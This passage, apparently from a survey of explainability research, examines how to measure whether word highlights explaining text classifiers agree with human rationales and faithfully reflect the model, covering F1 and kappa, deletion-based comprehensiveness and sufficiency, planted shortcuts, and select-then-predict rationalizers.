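For a single text, overlap always equals F1 / (2 − F1), so both measures rank highlights in the same order. But overlap is lower than F1 unless the match is perfect or there is no match, so the numbers aren't interchangeable. If the 0.73 for RaFoLa is an overlap of tokens, it corresponds to an F1 of about 0.84.

Many papers set a threshold for overlap, and small differences in the rule can change whether a highlight counts as a match. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues require an overlap of at least 0.5, so the example passes. DeYoung and colleagues, who compare separate passages rather than whole texts, require more than 0.5, so the same highlight would fail.

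**Cohen's kappa** also counts the words that both sides left unmarked. People and the model agree on 17 of the 20 words, three marked and 14 unmarked, so the observed agreement is 0.85. Some of that would happen by luck. People marked 20% of the words and the model 25%, so for random highlights of those lengths the expected agreement is

0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

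kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

With attribution methods, researchers can also check whether the words people marked tend to have the highest scores, without first turning the scores into a highlight. Jørgensen and colleagues also asked annotators to rank up to five words by importance. They compared these rankings with the methods' rankings, giving about 86% of the weight to the top three places.

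### Why F1 and kappa can disagree

F1 gives higher scores to long highlights when people have marked a lot of the text. Suppose people marked 10 of 20 words. A model that returns the whole text has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. Its kappa is zero because it does not distinguish between words. A second model that returns only four words, all among the ten, has a lower F1 of 0.57 but a higher kappa of 0.40. Brandl and Eberle chose kappa because F1 depends on how much of the text is marked and includes agreement expected by chance.

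The choice between F1 and kappa matters less for long texts with short highlights. If the 20-word review were part of a 945-word article, with the same words marked, F1 would still be 0.67 and kappa would rise to 0.67 too, because so few words would be marked that random highlights would rarely overlap. The ERASER figures for the longest and shortest texts fit this pattern. Kappa and F1 are both 0.62 for BoolQ, which has thousands of tokens per text, but kappa is 0.74 and F1 is 0.80 for e-SNLI, which has 16 tokens per text.

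The length effect also complicates the best-known finding about demographic differences in rationales. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that six demographic groups marked somewhat different words even when they all chose the same label. Young Black annotators' highlights generally overlapped least with those of other groups, and white annotators' highlights overlapped most. The researchers then compared each group's highlights with attribution highlights from 16 BERT-like classifiers. On two sentiment datasets, SST and a set of customer reviews, the classifiers' highlights matched those of older annotators better than those of younger annotators of the same ethnicity, except that younger white annotators matched better than older ones on SST.

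These comparisons used F1, and the researchers cut each classifier's highlights to the average length of the group's highlights. If both sides mark a random 25% of the words, the expected F1 is about 0.25, and it rises to about 0.33 if they mark 33%. Groups that mark more words therefore score higher even when the classifier's choices are random. On SST, older Black annotators marked 32% of the words and younger ones 25%. In all six comparisons of older and younger annotators, the classifiers agreed more with the group that marked more words. Length alone could produce the average gap of 0.054 between the best- and worst-matched groups. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would show whether any of the gap remains.

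The groups may still mark different words, but with 26 people per group on SST, each marking about ten sentences, a few unusually thorough annotators could shift a group's average. Ethnicity was also hard to establish, because many people recruited as Latino described themselves as white in the survey, and the researchers replaced them. The safest conclusion is that agreement with human rationales depends on who the annotators are.

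### Are the marked words enough for a model?

If human rationales contain all the evidence that matters, a classifier should make the same prediction from them alone. Carton, Rathore and Tan tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), using six datasets and several classifiers. The most accurate classifier was RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They deleted all the text outside the human rationale and measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell.

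For e-SNLI, RoBERTa's confidence in its original answer fell by 0.23 on average, and its accuracy also fell. For MultiRC, confidence fell by 0.15, but accuracy rose. For film-review sentences from SST, confidence fell by almost the same amount as for MultiRC, but accuracy dropped. RoBERTa's confidence in its original answer is therefore a poor guide to whether the marked words are enough to get the correct answer. The SST result also needs a qualification, because nobody had highlighted reasons in those sentences, and Carton and colleagues instead derived the rationales from existing sentiment ratings of words and phrases.

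Sometimes the annotator causes a failure. To support a claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, one annotator marked the release date but not the album's title, and RoBERTa's confidence fell sharply. In other cases, the rationale is fine and the classifier is at fault. An annotator marked "sits" and "laying" to show that two descriptions of a man on a couch contradict each other. Those words are enough for a person, but RoBERTa had not learned that they conflict, and its confidence again fell sharply.

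A classifier trained on full texts may also struggle with fragments because they are unfamiliar. When Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on rationales as well as testing it on them, accuracy improved on four of the six datasets, and on three of those four it exceeded the accuracy of training and testing on full texts. Earlier, Zaidan and colleagues had trained and tested on different kinds of text, with results that appear to conflict with these. When tested on complete reviews, their classifiers trained only on highlights did worse than those trained on reviews with the highlights removed.

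Carton and colleagues concluded that researchers should not simply treat human rationales as a gold standard. Many still do, at least for plausibility. Resck and colleagues call them ground truth and train classifiers on them so that attribution methods will highlight the same words. Treating rationales this way is reasonable if the aim is an explanation that people find natural, but it can't establish which words a classifier needs.

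### How well could a model be expected to do?

A perfect score is not a realistic target when annotators disagree. On the Climate-Fever subset, where the mean kappa between two annotators is 0.36, a model that copied one annotator exactly would score only about 0.36 against another. Gemma 3's 0.24, the best result of any model that Brandl and Eberle tested, is less poor when compared with 0.36 than with a perfect score. The same score on English SST sentences, where two trained annotators reached 0.73, would be clearly below human agreement.

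Agreement between annotators is only an approximate upper limit on a model's agreement with them, though. If eight annotators share a view of the evidence but each makes a few careless choices, a majority vote will remove most of those choices. A model that has learned the shared view could then agree with the vote more closely than any two annotators agree with each other.

Published agreement figures can also set the ceiling too high. For the film reviews in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of two annotators with a "majority vote" of the same two people. Average recall was 0.99 and precision 0.69, which suggests that the vote kept only words both had marked, so neither annotator could miss any of them. If so, the F1 between the two annotators was at most about 0.69, not the reported 0.80. The FEVER figure, the highest of the six, comes from only 24 documents.

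A fair ceiling also requires calculating agreement the same way for people and models. For Climate-Fever, Brandl and Eberle pooled all the annotated text to calculate kappa between people. For models, they calculated kappa separately for each claim, using only the extracts the model had classified correctly, and averaged the results. The 0.36 is therefore a rough guide to what a model could achieve there, and part of the gap between 0.36 and 0.24 may come from the difference in calculation.

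## How do deletion tests measure faithfulness, and what do they miss?

A deletion test checks a highlight by deleting part of the text and rerunning the classifier. If the highlighted words drove the prediction, the classifier's confidence in it should fall when those words are removed and hold steady when only they remain. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into the most widely used measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, though they considered how best to measure faithfulness an open question.

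### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Take an invented review: "The plot is dull and the acting is wooden, but the music is lovely." A classifier labels it negative with a probability of 0.90, and the highlight is "dull" and "wooden". Without those words the probability of "negative" is 0.35, and on those words alone it is 0.85. So

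comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and, despite its name, low sufficiency. Both scores can be negative. If the probability on "dull" and "wooden" alone were 0.97, because "lovely" was no longer there to count against the label, sufficiency would be −0.07. Both formulas use the label the classifier predicted, even when that prediction is wrong, because the test is about the classifier.

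Comprehensiveness and sufficiency detect different faults. If only "dull" is highlighted, "wooden" stays in the text after the deletion, so comprehensiveness is low even though "dull" may be sufficient. If the entire review is highlighted, sufficiency is zero, the best possible score, and comprehensiveness is usually close to its maximum, but the highlight explains nothing. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the highlight's length, and it is usually compared with the score for the same number of random words.

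### From one deletion to a curve

An attribution method scores every word, so a researcher can remove the words one at a time, from most to least important, and plot the probability after each step as a perturbation curve. Suppose one method ranks "dull" first, "wooden" second and "but" third, and the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.75, 0.35 and 0.30. The falls from 0.90 are 0.15, 0.55 and 0.60, which average 0.43. A second method ranks the same words "wooden", "but", "dull", and the probability falls to 0.78, 0.74 and 0.30, for an average fall of 0.29. Both methods reach 0.30 after three words, but the first has a higher average because it ranks the strongest evidence nearer the top.

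DeYoung and colleagues average scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, so that long and short texts are comparable. With a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, comprehensiveness averaged 0.19 for LIME's rankings, 0.13 for attention weights and 0.06 for random rankings. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, attention weights scored 0.037, almost the same as the random 0.034. On the film reviews, however, attention weights were the most plausible, as they matched human rationales best, while LIME matched them hardly better than random rankings.

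A language model that only lists the words behind its answer doesn't rank them, so its highlight gives one point on the curve instead of an average. When a closed model doesn't provide probabilities, researchers can use the flip rate, the share of examples whose predicted label changes after they mask the highlighted words. The invented review flips because the probability of "negative" falls to 0.35, which with two labels leaves 0.65 for "positive". Had it fallen only to 0.55, the label would have stayed the same and the test would have recorded no effect. A flip also depends on which labels the prompt allows, such as whether the model may answer "unknown".

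### Do the measures notice a meaningless highlight?

Deletion measures can contradict each other. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example in which four attribution methods explain the label of a positive review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked first on the number of words that had to be removed to flip the label but last on sufficiency, while occlusion did the reverse.

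To find out which faithfulness measures are more trustworthy, Chan and colleagues paired explanations from attribution methods with random scores for the same texts. A useful measure should rate the real explanation as more faithful than the random one. They generated 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and counted ties as failures.

| Measure | Prefers the real explanation (BERT) | Runs of the model per text |
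|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Share of words removed before the label flips | 67.6% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word flips the label | 8.1% | 1 |

The last figure is so low because removing one word, important or random, seldom flips a label, so nearly all the pairs tie. This is a reason to prefer probabilities to labels whenever a model provides them. But even comprehensiveness failed to score the real attribution above the random one for almost one pair in four. Some of those failures may be due to the attributions rather than the metric, since the experiment assumes that LIME, occlusion and gradients are more faithful than chance on each text. Telling real explanations from random ones is also easier than most practical comparisons, which are between two explanations that both look reasonable.

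### Text with holes in it

Without its highlighted words, the invented review reads "The plot is and the acting is, but the music is lovely." Classifiers are rarely trained on text like this, so their confidence could fall because the evidence is missing or because the text is strange. According to *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023), models like BERT are usually trained with 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, while a deletion test can mask up to 100%. Later training on a specific task may make the model lose its ability to handle masks at all.

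Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument. They point out that, for one particular trained classifier, removing the words clearly caused the change in the prediction. They worry instead about what determines the classifier's response to such a text. Suppose a developer trains BERT to label single words from a sentiment dictionary, and a researcher tests it by replacing the word with a mask. Every score then depends on the prediction for a lone mask, which never appeared in the training data. That prediction comes largely from the random starting weights and the training settings. Readers expect the score to reflect what the classifier learned about words, but in this case much of it does not.

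The simplest remedy is to replace the word with a marker that the model recognizes as a gap. Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost, assuming that they lose less when the altered text resembles their training data. Replacing words with BERT's mask token, or blocking the model's attention to them, worked best. On film-review sentences, cutting the words out lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points more than blocking attention did, and replacing their vectors with zeros lowered BERT's by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. This supports using markers rather than plain deletion for models like BERT, but it doesn't show that a written marker such as "[REDACTED]", explained in the prompt, works equally well for a chatbot.

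**Retraining after removal.** Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to mask the supposedly important words throughout the training data as well, and train a new model on what remains. The new model is then used to gaps, so if it does worse than one trained with random words masked, the supposedly important words carried useful information. Madsen and colleagues object that retraining takes a lot of compute, and that the pattern of gaps can reveal the correct label, since different labels lead to different gaps. Above all, the test measures a new model rather than the one the user wanted to know about.

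Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues prefer to train the classifier on texts with gaps from the start. Madsen and colleagues leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share, from none to all, of each text in the other half. They then compare the model's internal activations on the test texts with those on similarly masked validation texts, to check that the gaps are no longer unusual for the model. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training text with most of its words removed. In their experiments, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with gaps and almost eliminated the differences between the ways of removing words.

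Training classifiers on texts with gaps also changed the faithfulness scores. For BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, Hase and colleagues tried many random highlights per text and kept the best. Its comprehensiveness averaged 0.56 for ordinary classifiers and 0.32 for those trained with gaps. They conclude that strange inputs had made the ordinary classifiers easy to push towards very high or very low confidence. But the new training may instead have made the classifiers spread their reliance over more words, in which case the lower score is accurate for them but is little evidence about the ordinary ones. Someone who deploys the specially trained classifier can ignore this problem, because it is the model that was tested, but this remedy isn't available to someone testing an existing chatbot.

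**Partial removal.** Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, set randomly chosen numbers in each word's vector to zero instead of removing whole words. The share set to zero depends on the word's attribution score, so in their version of comprehensiveness a word scored 0.8 loses about 80% of its vector. When real explanations were again compared with random ones, this version gave the better score to the real one in 53% of pairs, compared with 39% for ordinary comprehensiveness. Both figures are far below those of Chan and colleagues, who used other attribution methods, partly different datasets and slightly different formulas, so a measure's result on this test evidently depends a lot on the set-up. Partial removal also requires a score for every word and access to the model's vectors, neither of which is available when a closed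 model returns only a list of words.

### Redundant evidence and leftover context

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) illustrates redundancy with the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Removing any one of the three adjectives leaves two others that support the same label. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.95 on the full sentence, 0.94 without "great" and 0.93 on "great" alone. The classifier may have used all three adjectives equally, but the comprehensiveness of "great" is only 0.01, which suggests that the classifier ignored it. Its sufficiency, at 0.02, suggests the opposite. When both values are low, redundancy is a likely explanation, but a classifier that answers "positive" to almost any text would produce the same pattern.

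Removing several words at once helps if the highlight contains all the redundant ones. For attribution methods, Madsen and colleagues also recalculate the scores after each removal, so that "superb" can receive a higher score once "great" is gone. Redundancy is harder to correct for in a language model's word list. If the prompt asks for the single most important word and the model names "great", the answer may be accurate and still fail the test because "superb" remains.

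Sufficiency has a related complication, because it also depends on the words outside the highlight. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) describe a film review for which a classifier was more confident when given only the human rationale, "the greatest family-oriented", than when given the full sentence. They asked whether good sufficiency means a human rationale is informative. If so, classifiers should benefit most from the rationales that have it.

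They tested this with four small models of 110 to 160 million parameters, on tasks including sentiment, hate speech and argument detection. They trained each classifier twice, once normally and once with a penalty that pulled the attention weights towards the words people had marked, and compared the two versions on unmarked test texts. In a separate experiment, they trained the models to pick out the rationale words themselves. Good sufficiency predicted neither better classification nor success at finding the words. The attention penalty sometimes helped, for example when BERT had to recognize arguments about topics absent from its training, but the gains varied by task and model.

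Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency mostly reflects the influence of the surrounding text. The effect also varied by model for the same human rationales: across the tasks, removing the context tended to lower BERT's confidence and raise that of ModernBERT, a newer related model. So a sufficiency score can't rate a rationale in general. It could still be a fair measure of faithfulness for one model, since the words that drive a classifier's current prediction may differ from those that would help train it.

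### The mask, the cut-off and the model

Deletion scores depend on choices unrelated to the explanation, such as what replaces the removed words. Hase and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between replacement methods, while Kamp and colleagues obtained similar sufficiency scores whether they cut words out or masked them. These results are compatible because Kamp and colleagues averaged over whole datasets, where a rise on one text can cancel a fall on another. The choice can still decide the result for a single review even if it barely changes the average.

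The number of words removed also affects the score. A language model that names ten words will usually score higher on comprehensiveness than one that names three, even if the extra seven are arbitrary. When an explanation ranks the words, researchers can avoid this by removing a fixed percentage of the text. When it only lists words, they have to either tell the model how many to name, which can change the answer, or compare each list with random lists of the same length.

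Deletion scores are also hard to compare between classifiers. *Normalized AOPC* (2024), named after the area over the perturbation curve, shows with toy models that the lowest and highest scores any explanation can achieve depend on the model's inner workings. One classifier may therefore score higher than another even if its explanations are no more faithful. The paper proposes normalizing the scores to remove this dependence, but this takes a lot of computation.

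A cheaper correction, which Zhao and Aletras take from Carton and colleagues, compares the fall with the one caused by blanking the entire text:

normalized comprehensiveness = [m(x) − m(x without r)] / [m(x) − m(blank text)]

If the classifier in the invented example gives "negative" a probability of 0.30 on blank text, the largest fall to expect is 0.60, and the observed fall of 0.55 is 92% of that. If the classifier is biased towards "negative" and gives it 0.80 on blank text, blanking everything lowers the probability by only 0.10, so a fall of 0.08 would count as a strong result. The correction divides by the fall from blanking the whole input, so it is undefined when that fall is zero.

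### Winning the test by construction

If a test deletes the top-ranked word and checks whether the label flips, no method can beat occlusion, because occlusion deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by the result. Zhou and Shah call a measure "solvable" when a method can search directly for the explanation with the best score. They show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are solvable too, at least approximately.

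Their search builds a ranking one word at a time. It tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising starts, tries every remaining word in second place, and continues until it has ranked every word. For a RoBERTa classifier of film-review sentences, the resulting rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for LIME and 0.22 for random rankings. Their sufficiency was 0.020, compared with 0.033 for LIME. The search was also slightly faster than LIME. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone would use LIME if these scores represent the quality of an explanation.

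A method optimized for a score may exploit the score's quirks. Zhou and Shah found few signs of this. When they deleted words in the order their method ranked them, the label flipped after 25% of the words on average, compared with 28% for LIME, although their search was not optimized for flips. When they shuffled the rankings slightly, the scores declined only a little faster than those of other methods. But counting deletions until the label flips closely resembles measuring comprehensiveness, so agreement between the two tests is weak evidence that either measures faithfulness.

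Hase and colleagues generated up to about a thousand random highlights for each text, scored each one with the classifier and kept the best. On sufficiency, this random search beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. A method can therefore score well by trying many highlights against the test, without any theory of how the classifier works.

The attribution methods LIME, SHAP and occlusion all choose words by measuring how the model's output changes when words are removed, which is nearly the same procedure as a deletion test. A language model that lists its reasons in one reply doesn't run such trials. If LIME scores higher than a self-explanation, part of its lead may come from its similarity to the test. The lead is still informative for someone who only wants to know which words would change the answer if removed, since that is what LIME estimates.

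### Planting the answer in the data

A fairer test would use a classifier whose reasons the researchers know but don't give to the method under test. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) create such classifiers by planting a shortcut in the training data. They add artificial tokens, written here as #0 and #1, to copies of real texts and set the label according to a rule. In the simplest rule, #0 means negative and #1 means positive. In another, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In the last, both appear and their order determines the label.

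The researchers then check that the classifier uses the shortcut. On new texts whose labels follow the rule, classifiers trained with it were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were right half the time, no better than guessing. The planted tokens must therefore drive the predictions, so a faithful attribution should rank them at the top. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for film-review sentences. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

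| Method | Classifier | One token | Token plus context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Length of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

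No method is best in every case. Gradient times input finds every planted token in the LSTM under the simplest rule, but fewer than a third of them in BERT. Small implementation choices also matter. With BERT, averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its norm reduced the share of planted tokens found from 0.99 to about 0.4.

The length of the gradient did almost perfectly here with BERT, but in Zhou and Shah's deletion tests with RoBERTa it had the worst scores of any real method, with a comprehensiveness of 0.33. One likely reason is that a length is never negative, so the method gives high scores both to words that support the label and to words that oppose it. In the invented review, it might rank "lovely" near the top. Deleting "lovely" makes the classifier more confident that the review is negative, which lowers comprehensiveness even though the word influenced the prediction.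 The deletion test therefore penalizes highlights that show influence in either direction rather than only support for the label.

Zhou and Shah also planted evidence, and their results show where deletion falls short. When they gave film reviews random labels and added a telltale word such as "terrible" or "excellent", their optimized rankings always put it first. In a harder version, they changed common words throughout the text according to the label, for example "a" for negative and "the" for positive, which altered 27% of the words on average. The optimized rankings then placed only 60% of the informative words at the top, and no method they tried exceeded 65%. Zhou and Shah point out that deleting "a" doesn't turn it into "the", so the test never measures how the classifier responds to the opposite evidence. Redundancy probably contributes too, because with so many words carrying the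 same signal, the classifier may need only some of them. This also makes the "known" answer less certain than it is for a single planted token.

Planted shortcuts are simple, and Madsen and colleagues doubt that results on altered data carry over to the models and datasets people care about. The results of Bastings and colleagues support that doubt, since they vary across networks and shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues recommend planting the kind of shortcut a developer suspects in the kind of model the developer uses, then using the outcome to choose an attribution method. This works for a classifier that the developer trains but is less practical for a large language model that somebody else has already trained.

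### Editing what a model believes

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created test cases for language models in which the faithful explanation is known. For a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make two versions of the same model. One has the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. For the first version, a good test of faithfulness should therefore rate this explanation higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer".

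They tried seven tests on two open models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and on four tasks, mostly supplying the false information in the prompt. No test was significantly better than chance for both models on every task, and none was significantly better for either model on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The most reliable test rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It picked the right explanation more than half the time in all eight combinations of model and task, but was significantly better than chance in only five. Another test, which replaces the reasoning with dots, picked the right explanation on fact-checking questions 82% of the time for Qwen and 28% for Gemma.

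Two of the tests almost never picked the right explanation, but most of these failures were ties. The tests give yes-or-no verdicts, and they usually gave both explanations the same one. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced the dots test to yes or no, its success with Qwen on the same questions fell from 82% to below 1%. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that flips reveal much less than probabilities.

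The explanations in this study are sentences, not highlights, so the percentages don't apply to comprehensiveness or sufficiency. The known answers are also imperfect. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by comparing how predictable each explanation was to the edited model. In the task that changed countries' capitals, the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable less than half the time. The models had probably kept some of their original knowledge, so a test that "failed" there may have been right. The fact-checking edits worked well, so the large gap between Qwen and Gemma on those questions is better evidence that the tests are unreliable.

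### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the existing tests of free-text explanations measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests change a model's input or its written reasoning and check whether its outputs are still consistent with each other. In their view, a faithful explanation has to be self-consistent, but a self-consistent one may be unfaithful, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes that happen to agree. When they ran the tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the results differed widely from test to test.

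Their own measure, CC-SHAP, gives a somewhat closer view of the model's inner workings. It uses Shapley values to calculate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They still call this a measure of self-consistency. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, it identified the right explanation in 32% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, the task and whether the explanation came before or after the answer.

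Parcalabescu and Frank explicitly exclude self-explanations that list the importance of words, and their argument is weaker for these. Deleting words can't reveal the line of reasoning that a free-text explanation describes, but a highlight only marks certain words as important, and deleting them tests that directly. The test can still mislead. A faithful highlight can fail because the remaining words carry the same information, and a poor one can pass because the classifier reacts to the gaps.

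Even a flawless deletion test would not answer one part of their objection. Suppose a language model classified the invented review by its use of "dull" and "wooden", but then named those two words only because most people would. The highlight would pass the test because it correctly identifies the words behind the label, but it would not be evidence that the model can report how it chose that label.

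## Are highlights faithful when the classifier sees nothing else?

Researchers need deletion tests because a classifier reads the whole text, so any word could have influenced the label. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) avoided this problem in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* with a select-then-predict classifier made of two networks. The selector reads the full text and marks each word as kept or dropped, and the predictor receives only the kept words.

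The selector learns which words to keep from labelled texts alone, without human rationales. Training adjusts both networks to lower a single cost:

cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches)

A switch is any point where the text passes from dropped words to kept ones or back, so the last term favours phrases over scattered words. Take the invented review "The plot is dull and the acting is wooden, but the music is lovely." Keeping only "dull" and "wooden" gives two words and four switches. Keeping everything from "dull" to "wooden" gives six words and two switches. For their beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, which would give both selections the same penalty of 10λ₁, so the choice between them would depend on which gives the better prediction.

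The selector is hard to train because it either keeps a word or drops it. Networks normally learn from gradients, but a tiny change in the selector's parameters usually leaves the selection unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. Lei and colleagues therefore have the selector give each word a probability of being kept, and draw selections at random from those probabilities. Training lowers the probability of each drawn selection in proportion to its loss, which over many draws shifts probability towards selections with lower loss. This works on average but is noisy. Even the invented review, with 14 words, has 16,384 possible selections, and the beer reviews averaged 145 words.

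The beer reviews came with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate (the feel of the beer in the mouth). When the classifier predicted the appearance rating, 96% of the words it kept came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that used attention weights. The figures for palate were 80% and 65%. This measure is coarse because "the" counts as much as "ruby" if both are in a sentence about appearance.

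### A pipeline without joint training

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found the joint training unstable. On sentences from film reviews, the F1 of Lei and colleagues' method ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 depending on the random seed. The method also tended to keep either the whole text or none of it, so they had to fix the length of the highlights.

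Their alternative trains the parts one after another. An ordinary classifier first learns from full texts. An attribution method based on either attention weights or gradients then scores the words in each text, and a simple rule keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring passage. Finally, a new classifier learns to predict the label from those snippets alone. The table shows the F1 of the best version of each method.

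| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | Joint training | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| AG News (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts only) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The pipeline loses little on long texts but a lot on SST, where 20% of an average sentence is three or four words.

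The design guarantees that no unselected word reaches the predictor. This holds even if the attribution scores misrepresent the first classifier, because the highlight explains the final one. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say why the pipeline selected those words or how the final classifier uses them; it might ignore most of them.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to the model that supplied the selection. A language model's list of important words could replace the attribution scores, and the new classifier would depend only on those words. But this would not show that the language model relied on them for its own answer.

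The guarantee also doesn't mean that the highlight contains good evidence. On MultiRC, where the task is to judge an answer to a question about a passage, people were right 69% of the time when they saw only the pipeline's best excerpts, compared with 65% for random excerpts and 87% for human rationales. Yet the final classifier did almost as well with the excerpts as an ordinary classifier did with full texts. Probably neither classifier made much use of the evidence that people need.

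### How a comma can carry the label

The predictor receives only the selected words, but the choice of words can convey information about the rest of the text, because the selector reads all of it. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can defeat the purpose of a highlight. Suppose the selector internally identifies the invented review as negative from "dull" and "wooden", then keeps only the comma, while in positive reviews it keeps only the full stop. The predictor learns that a comma means "negative" and a full stop means "positive", and the classifier becomes as accurate as the selector's hidden computation.

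This arrangement even lowers the penalty in the cost function. A lone comma is one token with two switches, so its penalty is 5λ₁, half that of "dull" and "wooden". Sufficiency can't detect the problem either, because the classifier already predicts from the highlight alone, so the score is always zero. DeYoung and colleagues regard select-then-predict models as inherently faithful, and for these models they report only agreement with human rationales. They are right in a narrow sense, since the comma did determine the predictor's output. But someone who asks why the review was labelled negative wants to know about "dull" and "wooden", which influenced only the selector.

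Yu and colleagues found signs of such a code in practice. They trained Lei and colleagues' method to judge the appearance of beers from short reviews and required very short highlights, and it mostly highlighted colours. For one positive review, it kept "dark-brown/black color" and left out the "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Since most of these reviews begin with the beer's colour, the selector could use particular colours to signal each label. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full reviews, which suggests the code did not work well on new reviews.

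Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), tested more directly whether the selection leaks the label. They trained a separate network to predict a classifier's label using only the positions of the kept and dropped words, not the words themselves. On long film reviews, the network was right 69% of the time with Lei and colleagues' method and 54% with the pipeline, compared with 50% for guessing. On news topics, the figures were 41% and 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. The pipeline may leak less because its training doesn't reward the selection for helping the final classifier.

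As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, finding a pattern that reveals the label doesn't prove that the predictor uses it. The pattern can also appear when the highlights mark real evidence. If disappointed reviewers tend to put their verdict at the end and enthusiastic ones at the start, highlighting the verdict will also reveal the label by its position. The experiment shows that the design allows leaks, but not how often they determine a prediction.

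### Checking the leftover words

As a remedy, Yu and colleagues propose a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector dropped. Training penalizes the selector unless this network does worse than the predictor by a set margin. If the selector keeps only a comma, the third network can easily predict "negative" from dropped words such as "dull" and "wooden", so training pushes the selector to move those words into the highlight.

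They also gave the selector a label that another classifier had predicted from the full text, which should make it easier to choose supporting words. The results below are for beer-appearance reviews, with highlights of about eight words. A classifier that read the full reviews was 87.1% accurate.

| Selection method | Accuracy from the highlight | Accuracy from the leftovers |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
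| Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Lei and colleagues, with the third network | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector given a label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Selector given a label, with the third network | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Giving the selector a label almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but the words outside the highlight were then more informative than the words left after random removal. The highlight conveyed the label but left out nearly all the evidence. With the third network, accuracy from the words outside the highlight fell by 12 points but was still far above the 50% expected from guessing, so even these highlights left out a lot of evidence.

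This remedy is also incomplete, because the third network can force the evidence into the highlight but can't force the predictor to use it. For example, a highlight of "dull", "wooden" and the comma would leave the third network little evidence, but the predictor could still base its output on the comma.

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) reviews later attempts to repair the design. One has the selector and predictor share the network that turns words into vectors, so that both respond to similar features and are less able to develop a private code. Another produces a separate highlight for each possible label. Others use several selectors, or add a predictor that receives all the words with different weights, to prevent the two networks from settling on a poor selection early in training. That can happen because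 the selector is trained using a predictor that hasn't yet learned what the words mean, and the predictor is trained on selections that are still close to random.

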